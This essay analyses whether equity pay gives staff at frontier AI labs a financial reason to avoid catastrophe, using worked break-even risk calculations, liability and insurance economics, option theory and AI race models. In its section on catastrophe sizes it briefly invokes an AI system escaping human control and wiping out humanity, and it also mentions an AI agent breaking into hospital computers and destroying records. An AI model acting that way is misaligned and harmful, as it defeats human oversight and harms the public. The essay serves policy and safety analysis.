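# Whether equity stakes give AI lab staff reason to avoid catastrophe

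## What AI lab staff own and why it might make them careful

Frontier AI companies, the few firms that build the most capable AI systems, pay their staff largely in shares of the company. Leaders of several of these firms have said publicly that the technology might cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. Some people find the share ownership reassuring because the shares would become worthless if the company caused a great disaster, so staff seem to have a strong financial reason to be careful. Others think that, on balance, the same shares give staff a reason to take too much risk.

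The roughly 5,300 employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, together held $232 billion of its equity when it listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, according to reports relayed in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026).

### How staff come to own part of the company

An equity stake is part ownership of a company, and staff may hold it as shares, stock options or restricted stock units. A share is a small fraction of the company, with a claim on the same fraction of its profits and sale price. A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a price the company fixes now, so it is worth exercising only if the share price rises above that price. Restricted stock units are shares the company promises to hand over on future dates if the employee still works there.

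Vesting is the process by which promised shares become an employee's own. If an engineer is promised 4,000 shares, with 1,000 vesting at the end of each year, and leaves after eighteen months, she keeps 1,000 and forfeits the rest. Employees who leave very early can end up with no shares. The researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

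Vested shares are still hard to sell while the company is private, because no public market for them exists. Staff may be able to sell through a tender offer, an organised sale in which investors buy shares from a private company's staff, or after a listing, or initial public offering, when anyone can buy the shares on a stock exchange. Even after a listing, insiders usually face a lock-up, a period in which they may not sell some or all of their shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* explains that lock-ups are meant to stop insiders from dumping stock at once. The restrictions can differ a good deal by rank. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reports that Anthropic employees could sell up to 10% of their locked-up shares from the first day, while the seven co-founders had to keep most of theirs for 365 days. Until she sells, our engineer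 is probably an undiversified holder, with most of her wealth in one company.

One legal rule sits behind all of these arrangements. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts or damages. If the company collapses owing $50 billion more than it has, the engineer's shares go to zero and her house and savings stay hers. (The rule protects her as an owner. A court may still hold her responsible for wrongs that she commits herself.)

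### The argument for caution

Stated exactly, the argument runs as follows.

1. Staff hold much of their wealth as equity in the company they work for.
2. A catastrophe that the company caused would make that equity worthless.
3. Staff can influence whether such a catastrophe happens.
4. So staff have a financial reason for caution.

The argument shows only that equity gives staff a reason to avoid catastrophe. It doesn't establish how strong that reason is, and other reasons may outweigh it. It also depends on an unstated assumption that staff would recognise the danger in time to act on it. The premises therefore don't support the stronger claim that staff would never gamble recklessly because they have so much to lose.

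The premise about wealth is secure for staff who have not yet been able to sell their shares, and weaker for those who have. Anthropic's own listing documents support the premise about share value. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that the company warned investors that a serious safety incident could bring reputational harm, public backlash and stricter regulation, all of which could hurt its business. Securities law requires companies to list such risks, so the warning is evidence that the mechanism is plausible, but little evidence of how likely it is. Anthropic added that an incident involving *any* frontier AI could do this kind of damage, so an employee's own caution protects her shares against only some of the disasters that could destroy their value.

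For ordinary staff, the argument seems weakest on influence. The financial reason for caution equals the value of a person's stake multiplied by how much they can reduce the probability of catastrophe. Suppose an engineer holds $10 million of equity and could lower that probability by one in 100,000 by raising objections in meetings for a month. Her equity gives her a reason worth $100 to object. A chief executive with $5 billion who can lower the probability by one percentage point has a reason worth $50 million. The argument therefore applies mainly to the few people who decide what the company trains and releases, and to the evaluators whose warnings they might heed.

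Published versions of the argument tend to be about staff's lives more than their shares. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, opens with an objection that the two expect from readers. If superintelligent AI would kill everyone, why would anyone build it, given that "If everyone dies, they die too"? Part of their answer is again the problem of influence. An engineer may think that everyone will probably die but that her own choices barely change the odds, since another company would carry on without her.

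Bostrom (2025) makes a version of this argument closer to shareholding in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, which proposes spreading ownership of AI companies widely across the world. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) He suggests that such a company's products may change the world so deeply that they affect its shareholders "in ways beyond direct profits", so shareholders' non-monetary interests would plausibly influence it more than they influence a typical company. Those interests presumably include staying alive. Bostrom gives no evidence from how actual shareholders have behaved.

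### What a delay costs

However, the LessWrong post *pay risk evaluators in cash not equity* points out that equity in an AI company will probably lose value if the company stops building and releasing new models. Employees whose job is to warn of danger therefore stand to lose large sums by doing so, and the post proposes paying them in cash instead. Coxon made a similar point about himself after resigning, telling Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." He was describing only his own incentives, but the same reasoning applies to anyone with unsold shares.

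The two claims are compatible. Shares can fall because of a disaster or a delay, and the financial incentive depends on which expected loss is larger. Suppose that postponing a release would certainly take 10% off the share price, and that going ahead carries some chance of a catastrophe that wipes the shares out. Our engineer with $10 million in shares would lose $1 million by waiting, so going ahead is better for her financially if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%. This is her break-even risk, the probability of catastrophe below which a decision-maker expects to gain by going ahead. The 10% fall is an invented number. For comparison, bridge engineers generally aim for a chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years, according to If Anyone Builds It.

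Competition further weakens the engineer's reason to be careful. Bostrom notes that if one company holds back a harmful product, a rival may release one instead. The engineer would then bear the losses from the delay, and the catastrophe might happen anyway.

Critics of the argument for caution press four further objections:

- Limited liability means that shareholders' losses stop at zero. However much damage the company does, its owners need not make up the difference.
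- The harm may exceed the company's value. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. This is a separate problem from limited liability, because even if courts could take the owners' houses as well, the total might not come near the damage.
- Equity can have a convex payoff, one that rises with success but stops falling at zero, so that wider swings raise its expected value. Suppose the engineer has an option to buy a share at $50. If the share is certain to stay at $50, the option is worth nothing. If the share has an even chance of ending at $100 or at zero, its average value is still $50, but the option is now worth $25 on average.
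- Staff may sell early. Someone who sells in a tender offer, or when a lock-up ends, keeps the proceeds if the shares later collapse, and the loss falls on the buyer.

### What equity adds to the reasons staff already have

AI lab staff have many reasons to avoid a catastrophe that are unrelated to their shares. They and their families live in the world it would damage. Most would dread being known for it, and presumably most have a conscience. These motives may well be stronger than money, and the caution they produce is easy to mistake for an effect of equity.

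To isolate the effect of equity, we can compare two engineers with the same job, influence and total pay, one paid partly in shares and the other wholly in cash. Both fear for their children, and both would lose their jobs and have a weaker CV if the company collapsed. Equity explains any remaining difference in their incentives, so the argument that it encourages caution succeeds only if the engineer with shares has, on balance, more reason to be careful than the one paid in cash.

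Survival is a stronger motive for caution than equity, yet it does not seem to have stopped the heads of AI companies from taking large risks, which gives some reason to doubt that equity would make staff careful. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car, including the driver. Häggström argues that the heads of AI companies know they are in a comparable position. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation at between 10 and 25 percent. Häggström's possible explanations for why they go ahead include the belief that someone else will do it otherwise, a company culture of "we can handle it", and short-term market incentives, though he admits that he is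 speculating about other people's minds.

Yudkowsky and Soares add historical cases of people who harmed themselves with their own inventions, such as Thomas Midgley Jr., who got lead poisoning from the lead he insisted was safe. These cases are hand-picked, so they can't show how often personal danger fails to make people careful. The conduct of AI executives also doesn't show that fear for their lives has no effect, since they might be more reckless without it. But if the risk of death can fail to make people careful enough, it would be surprising if the risk of a fall in the value of their shares reliably did.

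### Payable, unpayable and terminal catastrophes

How well the argument does depends heavily on the size of the disaster.

A payable catastrophe is harm that the company could pay for. An AI agent might, for example, break into a hospital chain's computers and destroy records, at a cost of $3 billion. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its listing at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, so it could pay that amount. The second premise requires the shares to become worthless, which would not happen here, but the argument works without it. If the company's value falls by exactly the damages, an engineer with $10 million in shares loses $20,000, while her colleague with cash loses nothing. Her loss grows in proportion to the harm. Provided that the victims can sue and win, equity gives staff a financial reason to be careful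 that is about the right size relative to their share of the profits, which makes payable catastrophes the strongest case for the argument.

An unpayable catastrophe is one that most people survive but that causes more harm than the company's assets can cover, such as a pandemic started with a pathogen that AI helped design. The engineer with shares survives but loses all of them, while her colleague keeps his savings. Equity therefore adds a reason for caution, but that reason stops growing once the damage is large enough to bankrupt the company. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* illustrates this with a company worth $800 billion and an event that causes $5 trillion in damage. The owners can lose at most $800 billion, or 16 cents for each dollar of harm. Much of the company's value is goodwill that would vanish in a crisis, so the essay assumes that claims of $400 billion would already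 bankrupt it, and any larger claim would leave the owners no worse off. Insurance may not cover the rest. Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer and potentially of the whole industry, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

A terminal catastrophe kills everyone, including shareholders. The standard example is an AI system that escapes human control and wipes out humanity. Both engineers have an overwhelming personal reason to avoid this, but AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* observes that most of the harm of extinction falls on other people, so someone who risks it for private gain will take more risk than is socially optimal. Equity does not narrow that gap, because extinction would make the engineer's shares worthless but also her colleague's cash.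 Her fortune may give her more to live for, but $10 million in the bank would do the same. Equity therefore gives her no more reason than cash would to avoid a terminal catastrophe. It also gives her some reason to risk one, since her shares, unlike his savings, rise in value if the company goes ahead and everyone survives.

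## Theory: limited liability and harms larger than the company

The amount of risk that shares make worth taking depends on how much the company gains by not waiting. Suppose its owners must choose between releasing a powerful AI system now and delaying it until they know it is safe. If they delay, the company is worth a known amount. If they release now, it is worth more if all goes well and nothing if the system causes a catastrophe. Owners who care only about the average value of their shares will release whenever the higher value, multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe, exceeds the value under delay. Rearranging that condition gives their break-even risk:

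break-even risk = 1 − (value if delayed ÷ value if released now)

### The owners' threshold

A company might be worth $1.5 trillion if it delays a release and $1.8 trillion if it releases now and avoids catastrophe. Its owners would break even at a one-in-six (16.7%) risk of destroying the company, because a five-in-six chance of $1.8 trillion has an expected value of $1.5 trillion. They would therefore expect to gain from a release with a 10% chance of destroying the company.

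Anthropic has had both values, although the difference between them did not come from a release decision. The lower one is its valuation at the listing, including stock options and promised shares (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation*, 2026). The higher one is its value at the end of the first day's trading (The Paypers, *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*).

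The size of a person's stake doesn't affect the threshold. A successful release would raise the value of our engineer's shares from $10 million to $12 million. Anthropic's seven co-founders together hold about 10% of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at the listing price according to The Paypers, and their stake would rise to $180 billion. All of them break even at 16.7%. A larger stake makes the decision matter more to its holder, but it doesn't make her more cautious if she weighs a dollar lost the same as a dollar gained.

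The threshold does depend on the reward for speed. If releasing now added only 1% to the company's value, the owners would break even at a risk of about 1%. If it doubled the value, they would accept a risk of up to 50%. Equity therefore encourages caution most when rushing would gain the owners little, which is probably when caution is easiest anyway.

Compared with her colleague who is paid in cash, the engineer has an extra reason to delay if the chance of catastrophe is above 16.7%, and an extra reason to release if it is below. Her shares therefore give her an extra reason to release even at a 5% chance of catastrophe, which would alarm most people.

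### Adding the harm to other people

So far the only losers are shareholders. We can find the risk society should accept by adding up everyone's gains and losses, including the shareholders'.

In the first case, an accident would do $0.5 trillion of damage, and the company could pay for all of it and keep its other business. Releasing the system now gains the owners $0.3 trillion for certain and costs them $0.5 trillion if the accident happens, so they break even when the probability of an accident is 60% (0.3 ÷ 0.5). At that probability, the average damage bill is $0.3 trillion, which equals the gain from release. Society's threshold is also 60%, because the owners fully compensate the victims.

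Now suppose the system helps someone start a pandemic that kills 10 million people. American government agencies value a life at around $10 million when they judge safety policies, based on what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to escape a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. At that value, the pandemic costs $100 trillion. The owners still lose only their $1.8 trillion, so their threshold stays at 16.7%. Society would gain the same $0.3 trillion from the release but lose $101.8 trillion in the catastrophe, so its threshold is about 0.3%. At any risk between 0.3% and 16.7%, the owners would expect to profit from a release that society should refuse.

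The gap is much wider for extinction. About 8.1 billion lives valued at $10 million each come to $81,000 trillion, so society breaks even at a risk of extinction of roughly 1 in 270,000.

These sums leave out the product's benefits to its users. Suppose releasing now would bring users benefits worth $3 trillion more than they pay, and a catastrophe would destroy those benefits too. Society would then gain $3.3 trillion if all went well, and forgo or lose a total of $104.8 trillion if there were a pandemic. Its threshold would rise from 0.3% to about 3.1%. Owners of a very useful product can therefore be too timid about small risks as well as too bold about large ones. Society's threshold would still be less than a fifth of the owners'.

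| What a release now might cause | Owners break even at | Society breaks even at |
|---|---|---|
| Company worthless, nobody else harmed | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| $0.5 trillion of harm, which the company pays | 60% | 60% |
| $100 trillion of harm | 16.7% | about 0.3% |
| The same, with $3 trillion of user benefits at stake | 16.7% | about 3.1% |
| Human extinction | 16.7% | about 1 in 270,000 |

The sum omits a good deal else, and the omissions don't all point the same way.

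- **Lives that AI might save.** If an earlier release led to treatments that saved a million people who would die during the delay, society would gain another $10 trillion, and its threshold for extinction would rise to about 1 in 7,900.
- **Danger that remains after a delay.** If waiting only halved the chance of catastrophe, the owners would break even at 28.6% and society, in the pandemic case, at about 0.6%.
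- **The price of a life outside America.** At a worldwide average of $2 million per life, the extinction threshold would be 1 in 54,000.
- **People not yet born.** Counting them at all would push society's threshold down again, perhaps a very long way.

None of these changes brings society's threshold for extinction anywhere near the owners' 16.7%. A benefit would have to be worth thousands of trillions of dollars to do that.

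### What avoiding extinction is worth

The economist Charles Jones took another approach to the social side of this comparison. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), he assumed that someone will develop advanced AI and asked how much a country should spend on making it safer. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than America's annual output per person of about $85,000.

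Jones assumes that money can't remove the risk entirely. If it could, that figure would justify enormous spending. In his main case, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, at most half of that risk is avoidable, and spending a year's national output would remove half of the avoidable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn assumptions, including extinction risks between zero and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output but was zero in a third of the runs, typically those where the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

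The weak point is that nobody has good data on how much safety a dollar buys. On the other hand, the main results count only people alive today. Adding one future generation of the same size raises the best level of spending in the main case from 15.8% to 29.5%.

Removing a 1% chance of extinction is worth $18 billion to the owners of our $1.8 trillion company, counting only the value of their shares. At Jones's figure of $100,000 per person, it is worth about $34 trillion to Americans alone. Jones doesn't model the labs' choices, but he writes in his conclusion that what AI labs do has "huge externalities", meaning costs and benefits that fall on people outside the decision.

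Owners would die with everyone else. Suppose the engineer values her own survival at $100 million, ten times the official figure and in addition to her shares. A successful release earns her $2 million, while extinction costs her $112 million, so she breaks even at about a 1.8% chance of extinction. Self-preservation makes her far more careful than her shares do, but her threshold is still nearly 5,000 times society's because she counts only her own life out of 8.1 billion.

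AI Impacts, a research group, describes how someone could sincerely want humanity to survive and still have a reason to risk a catastrophe. In its example, a person must decide whether to deploy the largest AI model yet built, which she thinks has a 1% chance of being dangerous. She values humanity's future a lot, but less than ten times as much as her career, which would be badly damaged if she called off the project. Suppose the damage amounts to a fifth of what her career is worth to her. Stopping is then worthwhile only if she values humanity's future more than twenty times as much as her career, and she doesn't. Some people surely do value it that highly, and the example can't show how many people in AI companies are like her.

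The risk from a single AI release could fall in the range where owners and society disagree. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Those estimates cover AI as a whole, so a single release should carry much less risk. Even a hundredth of the lower estimate, 1 in 2,000, would be acceptable to the owners in our example, but if the danger is extinction, it would be more than a hundred times too high for society.

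### Why liability law leaves the gap open

Courts exist partly to close gaps like this, by making those who cause harm pay for it. They succeed in the $0.5 trillion case. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analyzed cases where the harm is larger than the assets of whoever causes it. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that leaves him owing $100,000 the same as one that leaves him owing $30,000, since he loses everything either way. As a result, he may take up activities that are too dangerous to be worthwhile, and he may spend too little on precautions when he does.

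Shavell's example of the first is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The second arises because precautions are worthwhile for society until another dollar spent prevents only a dollar of expected harm, but the company stops when another dollar saves it only a dollar of expected payments. Suppose a safeguard would lower the chance of the $100 trillion pandemic by one in a thousand. It would prevent $100 billion of expected harm to other people but save our owners only $1.8 billion, so they would refuse to buy it for $2 billion.

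Limited liability accounts for only part of this. Suppose courts could also seize the shareholders' other assets, worth another $3 trillion. The shareholders would then be staking $4.8 trillion to gain $0.3 trillion. Their break-even risk would fall from 16.7% to 6.25%, which is still about twenty times society's 0.3%.

The legal rule also affects how much care a company takes. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less than reasonable care. Shavell found that a shortage of assets reduces precautions less under negligence, because taking reasonable care removes the whole liability. Suppose a set of safeguards costs $12 billion and would halve a 1% risk of the pandemic. Under strict liability, the safeguards save the owners only $9 billion in expected payments, so the owners refuse them. Under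 negligence, they save the full $18 billion, so the owners buy them.

This supports relying on the courts, but it has limits. A court must be able to determine what reasonable care was, which is hard for a technology that changes every few months. A company with few enough assets will still choose to be negligent. And a company that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the harm it still causes, so it may release dangerous systems too often.

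*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to firms that use AI agents. Each firm weighs the revenue from its agents against the cost of computing, the cost of checking their work and the liability it actually faces. As that liability approaches zero, spending on checks falls towards the lowest feasible level. Like Shavell's result, this comes from a model of profit-maximising firms. Whether real owners respond in the same way has to be judged from the field evidence on changes in liability law.

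After a terminal catastrophe, there would be no claimant to sue and no court to hear the case. The expected legal penalty for causing human extinction is therefore zero. Raising more capital would help a company cover the damages from a pandemic, but it wouldn't change this penalty. The law can influence the risk of extinction only in advance, for instance through safety rules or penalties for near misses. The owners' 16.7% threshold still holds in this case, but it comes entirely from the prospect of losing their shares.

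### Insurance

Insurance could in principle make a company pay in advance for harm too large for it to compensate afterwards. If a release carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the $100 trillion pandemic, a fair premium for full cover is $100 billion. A company worth $1.8 trillion could afford that, but having to pay it would probably make the company reconsider the release, or at least its safeguards.

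But such a company has little reason to buy liability insurance. If Shavell's man with $30,000 insures himself for $100,000, 70% of his premium pays for losses he would never have borne himself. For our company facing the pandemic, the share would be about 98%. Shavell concludes that anyone in this position who doesn't mind risk will buy no insurance unless the law requires it. Insurance can also make matters worse. If the insurer can't observe how careful a company is, the premium won't fall when the company takes more precautions, and the company may take fewer than it would with its own assets at stake.

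Insurers may lack the capacity and expertise to sell the cover anyway, as Anthropic warned investors in its 2026 share prospectus. The passage, quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, says the company might not get cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, "or at all", which would leave it with large uninsured losses. Companies must list such risks, but insurers' own behaviour supports the warning. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 American states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. One reason for their reluctance, according to the economics publication EconoFact, is that they lack reliable data on past incidents to predict the risk.

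A lack of insurance can also support the argument for caution. If an uninsured company can afford to pay for the harm it causes, the money comes from its owners, which gives them a strong reason to avoid that harm. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* relays a 2025 report that OpenAI had only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money for lawsuits.

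### The defender's reply

Someone who thinks equity makes staff careful can accept all of this and reply that companies usually have smaller accidents before a catastrophe. Those accidents hurt owners through lawsuits, regulation and lost customers.

In 2025 a federal judge allowed nearly every American author whose books Anthropic had copied from pirated sources to sue as a group. Obsolete's *Anthropic Faces Potentially “Business-Ending” Copyright Lawsuit* reports that the legal maximum for damages was hundreds of billions of dollars, while investors had valued the company at $61.5 billion that March. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion and, according to The Decoder, used its own resources to help pay. The case was about copyright and is weak evidence about safety, but it shows that courts can reach the owners' money.

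In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched them off for all customers to comply. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the government later lifted the restrictions, but Anthropic thinks similar actions could follow. The evidence on customers is more limited than the evidence on regulation, and consists only of the company's own warnings to investors. These include lost customers and revenue, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*.

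The reply makes a real difference to the worked example. Suppose that releasing now also carries a 20% chance of a lesser incident that costs the company $0.5 trillion in damages, fines and lost business. The average value of a release that avoids catastrophe falls from $1.8 trillion to $1.7 trillion, and the owners' break-even risk of catastrophe falls from 16.7% to 11.8%. If the chance of a lesser incident were 60%, the owners would gain nothing by releasing now, even with no risk of catastrophe.

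The strength of this discipline depends on who gets hurt. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) distinguishes product accidents, which harm a company's customers, from accidents that harm outsiders. It finds that market forces reinforce liability for product accidents and small risks, but provide too little discipline for catastrophic harm to outsiders. (Trout works for an AI insurance company, which would benefit from the conclusion that markets need insurers' help, though it did not fund the research.) The distinction seems right. A hospital will drop a supplier whose AI system destroys its records, but customers may tolerate a product that mainly endangers other people. AI Impacts gives the hypothetical example of a client who can pay $100 for an AI lawyer or $10,000 for a human one. She believes that handing resources to such systems is gradually disempowering humanity,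 but she still chooses the AI lawyer because her own choice adds so little to the problem.

Obsolete points out that judges often cut huge damages awards and rarely issue rulings that would put a major company out of business. Owners may therefore expect to lose less than the company's full value even when the harm exceeds that value.

The defender's argument also requires that precautions against small accidents prevent large ones. Some probably do, such as better computer security and more testing before release, but others don't. A company can stop its chatbot from insulting customers or inventing legal cases without making it harder for a terrorist to get help with a pathogen. In the worked example, a company that removed the 20% chance of a lesser incident in this way would raise its owners' break-even risk from 11.8% back to 16.7% without making the catastrophe less likely.

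## Theory: option-like pay, fear of loss, rivals and early selling

The owners who break even at a 16.7% risk hold ordinary shares and care as much about a dollar lost as a dollar gained. Many AI lab staff probably differ from them in one or both ways. Some hold stock options, which can reward gambling more than shares do. Losing nearly everything they own would also hurt most staff much more than gaining the same amount would please them.

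### Shares as a call option

The stock options that staff hold are call options, which give them the right to buy shares at a fixed price, called the exercise price. *On the pricing of corporate debt* (Merton, 1973) treated the shares of an indebted company as a call option too. Suppose a company must repay $80 million next year. If it is worth $100 million at that point, the owners repay the lenders and keep $20 million. If it is worth only $60 million, they hand the company over to the lenders and lose nothing further. In effect, the owners have the right to buy the company from its lenders for $80 million. Wider swings in the company's value make that right more valuable, because the owners collect the extra gains while the lenders absorb most of the extra losses.

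Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, argued that nobody would lend $100 million to an entrepreneur who had put in only $10,000, since he would have a strong incentive to back long shots with very high payoffs. They compared his position to playing poker with borrowed money when he can lose only a small stake. Such an owner may even prefer a project that lowers the company's total value, if it shifts enough value from the lenders to him.

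Suppose the company in our example has assets worth $1.5 trillion but owes lenders $1.2 trillion. The owners' stake is worth $0.3 trillion if they delay the release and $0.6 trillion if they release now and avoid catastrophe, so they break even at a 50% risk of catastrophe. At a 40% risk, releasing now raises the average value of their stake to $0.36 trillion. The average value of the lenders' claim falls from $1.2 trillion to $0.72 trillion, and the company's total value falls by $0.42 trillion on average.

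Jensen and Meckling point out that lenders can foresee this and will charge more or insist on contract terms that restrict what the company does, so the owners bear the cost. The people an AI disaster would hurt have no such contract. They can't demand a higher interest rate for the risk or set conditions on when the company may release a model. Jensen and Meckling observe that limited liability shifts risk rather than eliminating it. In this case, the public bears the risk without compensation.

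### Which stakes behave like options

Suppose an employee has an option to buy a share at $100, and the option is about to expire. The share will be worth $100 if the company delays a release and $120 if the release succeeds, so the option will pay her nothing after a delay and $20 after a successful release. A catastrophe would leave the option worthless, but so would a delay, so her expected payoff from the option is higher with a release at any risk of catastrophe below 100%.

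That is the extreme case, because employee options usually last for years and keep some value after a delay, since the price may rise later. If the option were worth $10 after a delay and $25 after a successful release, she would break even at a 60% chance of failure. An old option with an exercise price of $5 behaves almost exactly like a share.

| What the employee holds | Value after a delay | Value after a successful release | Break-even risk |
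|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary share, no company debt | $100 | $120 | 16.7% |
| Old option, exercise price $5 | $95 | $115 | 17.4% |
| Share in a company that owes 80% of its assets | $20 | $40 | 50% |
| New option with years to run | $10 | $25 | 60% |
| New option about to expire | $0 | $20 | any risk below 100% |

Early start-ups belong near the bottom of the table because their investors often have the right to get their money back from a sale before staff receive anything. If that claim is $15 million and the company is worth $16 million, the staff's shares are worth $1 million in total. Suppose a gamble could raise the company's value to $30 million and the value of their shares to $15 million. The staff would break even on the gamble at a 93% risk of losing everything, compared with 47% if no investors were ahead of them.

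By contrast, an ordinary share in a company worth $1.5 trillion with little debt loses a tenth of its value when the company does, and the two keep falling in proportion almost all the way down to zero. Because the payoff is nearly linear, the objection that equity rewards wild swings has little force for someone who holds such shares. The objection applies mainly to harm that the company couldn't pay for, where the owners can leave victims' claims unpaid, much as they could a lender's.

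### Fear of losing a fortune

A convex payoff may not make someone want more risk, because an undiversified holder may dislike swings that would raise her average wealth. Carpenter (2000), in *Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?*, solved for the best strategy of a risk-averse manager who is paid with a call option on the assets he controls and can keep adjusting how risky they are. Sometimes the manager took less risk than he would have taken with his own money, and giving him more options made him reduce the risk further.

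But the riskiness he chose rose without limit as the value of the assets approached zero. When the share price is far below the exercise price, an option is nearly worthless, and only a large rise in the share price would make it worth exercising. On this reasoning, options are more worrying at a lab whose share price has collapsed than at one that is thriving.

The economist Stephen Ross explained in 2004 why options have mixed effects on risk-taking. Their convex payoff rewards risk, but they can also magnify the effect of the share price on the holder's wealth. For example, at a share price of $100, 10,000 shares and 40,000 options with an exercise price of $75 would each fetch $1 million. If the price falls by $20, the shareholder loses $200,000 and the option holder loses $800,000. The option holder may therefore be more anxious to keep the price steady. This magnification is more likely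 to outweigh convexity when the share price is well above the exercise price.

Holders of ordinary shares can also fear losses. Economists often model this fear with logarithmic utility, in which every doubling of wealth adds the same satisfaction. Going from $1 million to $2 million is then as good as going from $30 million to $60 million.

Consider a researcher with $1 million outside the company and $50 million in its shares. If the company waits, she has $51 million. A successful release would raise her shares to $60 million and her total to $61 million, a gain of about a quarter of a doubling. A catastrophe would leave her with $1 million, almost six halvings below $61 million. If each doubling of her wealth matters equally to her, she breaks even at a 4.4% risk of catastrophe (0.258 ÷ 5.93). If she were indifferent to risk, she would break even at 16.7%.

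This supports the argument for caution, because having so much of her wealth in one place makes her almost four times as careful as the owners in our earlier example. However, 4.4% is still nearly fifteen times the risk society should accept in the pandemic case. At a 1% risk, her shares still give her a reason to release, while a colleague with $51 million in cash has no financial reason either way.

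Her threshold depends heavily on how much she fears a loss. Under logarithmic utility, an extra dollar matters half as much to someone twice as rich. If it mattered only a quarter as much, her threshold would fall from 4.4% to about 0.3%, roughly the same as society's in the pandemic case. That match is a coincidence, since her calculation doesn't count the victims. If she could count on her skills to earn her another $4 million whatever happened, her threshold under logarithmic utility would instead rise to 6.5%.

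### What selling changes

Suppose that before the decision she sells $30 million of her shares at the current price, ignoring tax. She then has $31 million outside the company and $20 million in shares, which a successful release would raise to $24 million. A catastrophe would leave her with $31 million instead of $1 million, and her break-even risk rises from 4.4% to 13.2%.

| The researcher's attitude to risk | Break-even risk before selling | After selling $30 million |
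|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to it | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Logarithmic utility | 4.4% | 13.2% |
| Stronger fear of loss, as above | 0.3% | 10.1% |

Selling therefore undoes most of the caution that came from having everything in one company, especially for the people who were most afraid. It doesn't make her keen on the release, though, because her gain from a successful one has shrunk from $10 million to $4 million. If she sold every share, she would be in the same position as the colleague with cash. The problem arises when someone sells enough shares to feel safe but still has enough left to profit from a release.

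Selling her shares protects her only if she lives to use the money. She would live to use it in a payable or an unpayable catastrophe, although a pandemic might also damage her house, her bank and her other investments. In a terminal catastrophe, the $30 million would be as useless as the shares, and selling would have helped her only if she had spent some of the money beforehand.

Selling may even make her more careful about extinction. Suppose she values her own survival at $100 million on top of her wealth and is otherwise indifferent to risk. Before selling, she stands to gain $10 million from a successful release and to lose $161 million if everyone dies, so she breaks even at a 6.2% chance of extinction. After selling, she stands to gain only $4 million, and her threshold falls to 2.6%. If she had also spent $20 million, the threshold would be 3.0%, because she would have less to lose.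 The $100 million is an invented figure, but any large value gives the same pattern. So early selling is a good objection to the claim that equity makes staff cautious about disasters they would survive, but a poor objection to the same claim about extinction.

### Rivals raise the cost of waiting

All these calculations assume the company keeps its $1.5 trillion value if it waits, but a rival might use the delay to take its customers. If waiting cut the company's value to $0.9 trillion, the owners would break even at a 50% risk of catastrophe instead of 16.7%.

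Fear of loss helps less here, because waiting can now lose money too. The researcher who hasn't sold has $50 million in shares, which would fall to $30 million during the delay. Under logarithmic utility, her break-even risk rises from 4.4% to 16.5%. If she had already sold $30 million of shares, it would rise from 13.2% to 42.9%.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between zero and one. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster. A team's payoff is one if it wins and avoids disaster, zero if there is a disaster, and one minus its "enmity", a measure of how much it minds losing, if another team wins and avoids disaster.

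Suppose capability varies over the same range as safety, nobody knows how capable any team is, and losing is as bad as disaster. Two teams will each choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If losing were only half as bad as disaster, two teams would take every precaution. Shares create some of this aversion to losing. Someone whose fortune is all in one lab is worse off when another lab wins, whereas an investor with equal stakes in every lab has little reason to mind which comes first.

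Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race can become more dangerous when rivals know each other's capabilities. For the two bitter rivals, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from one half to two thirds, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.
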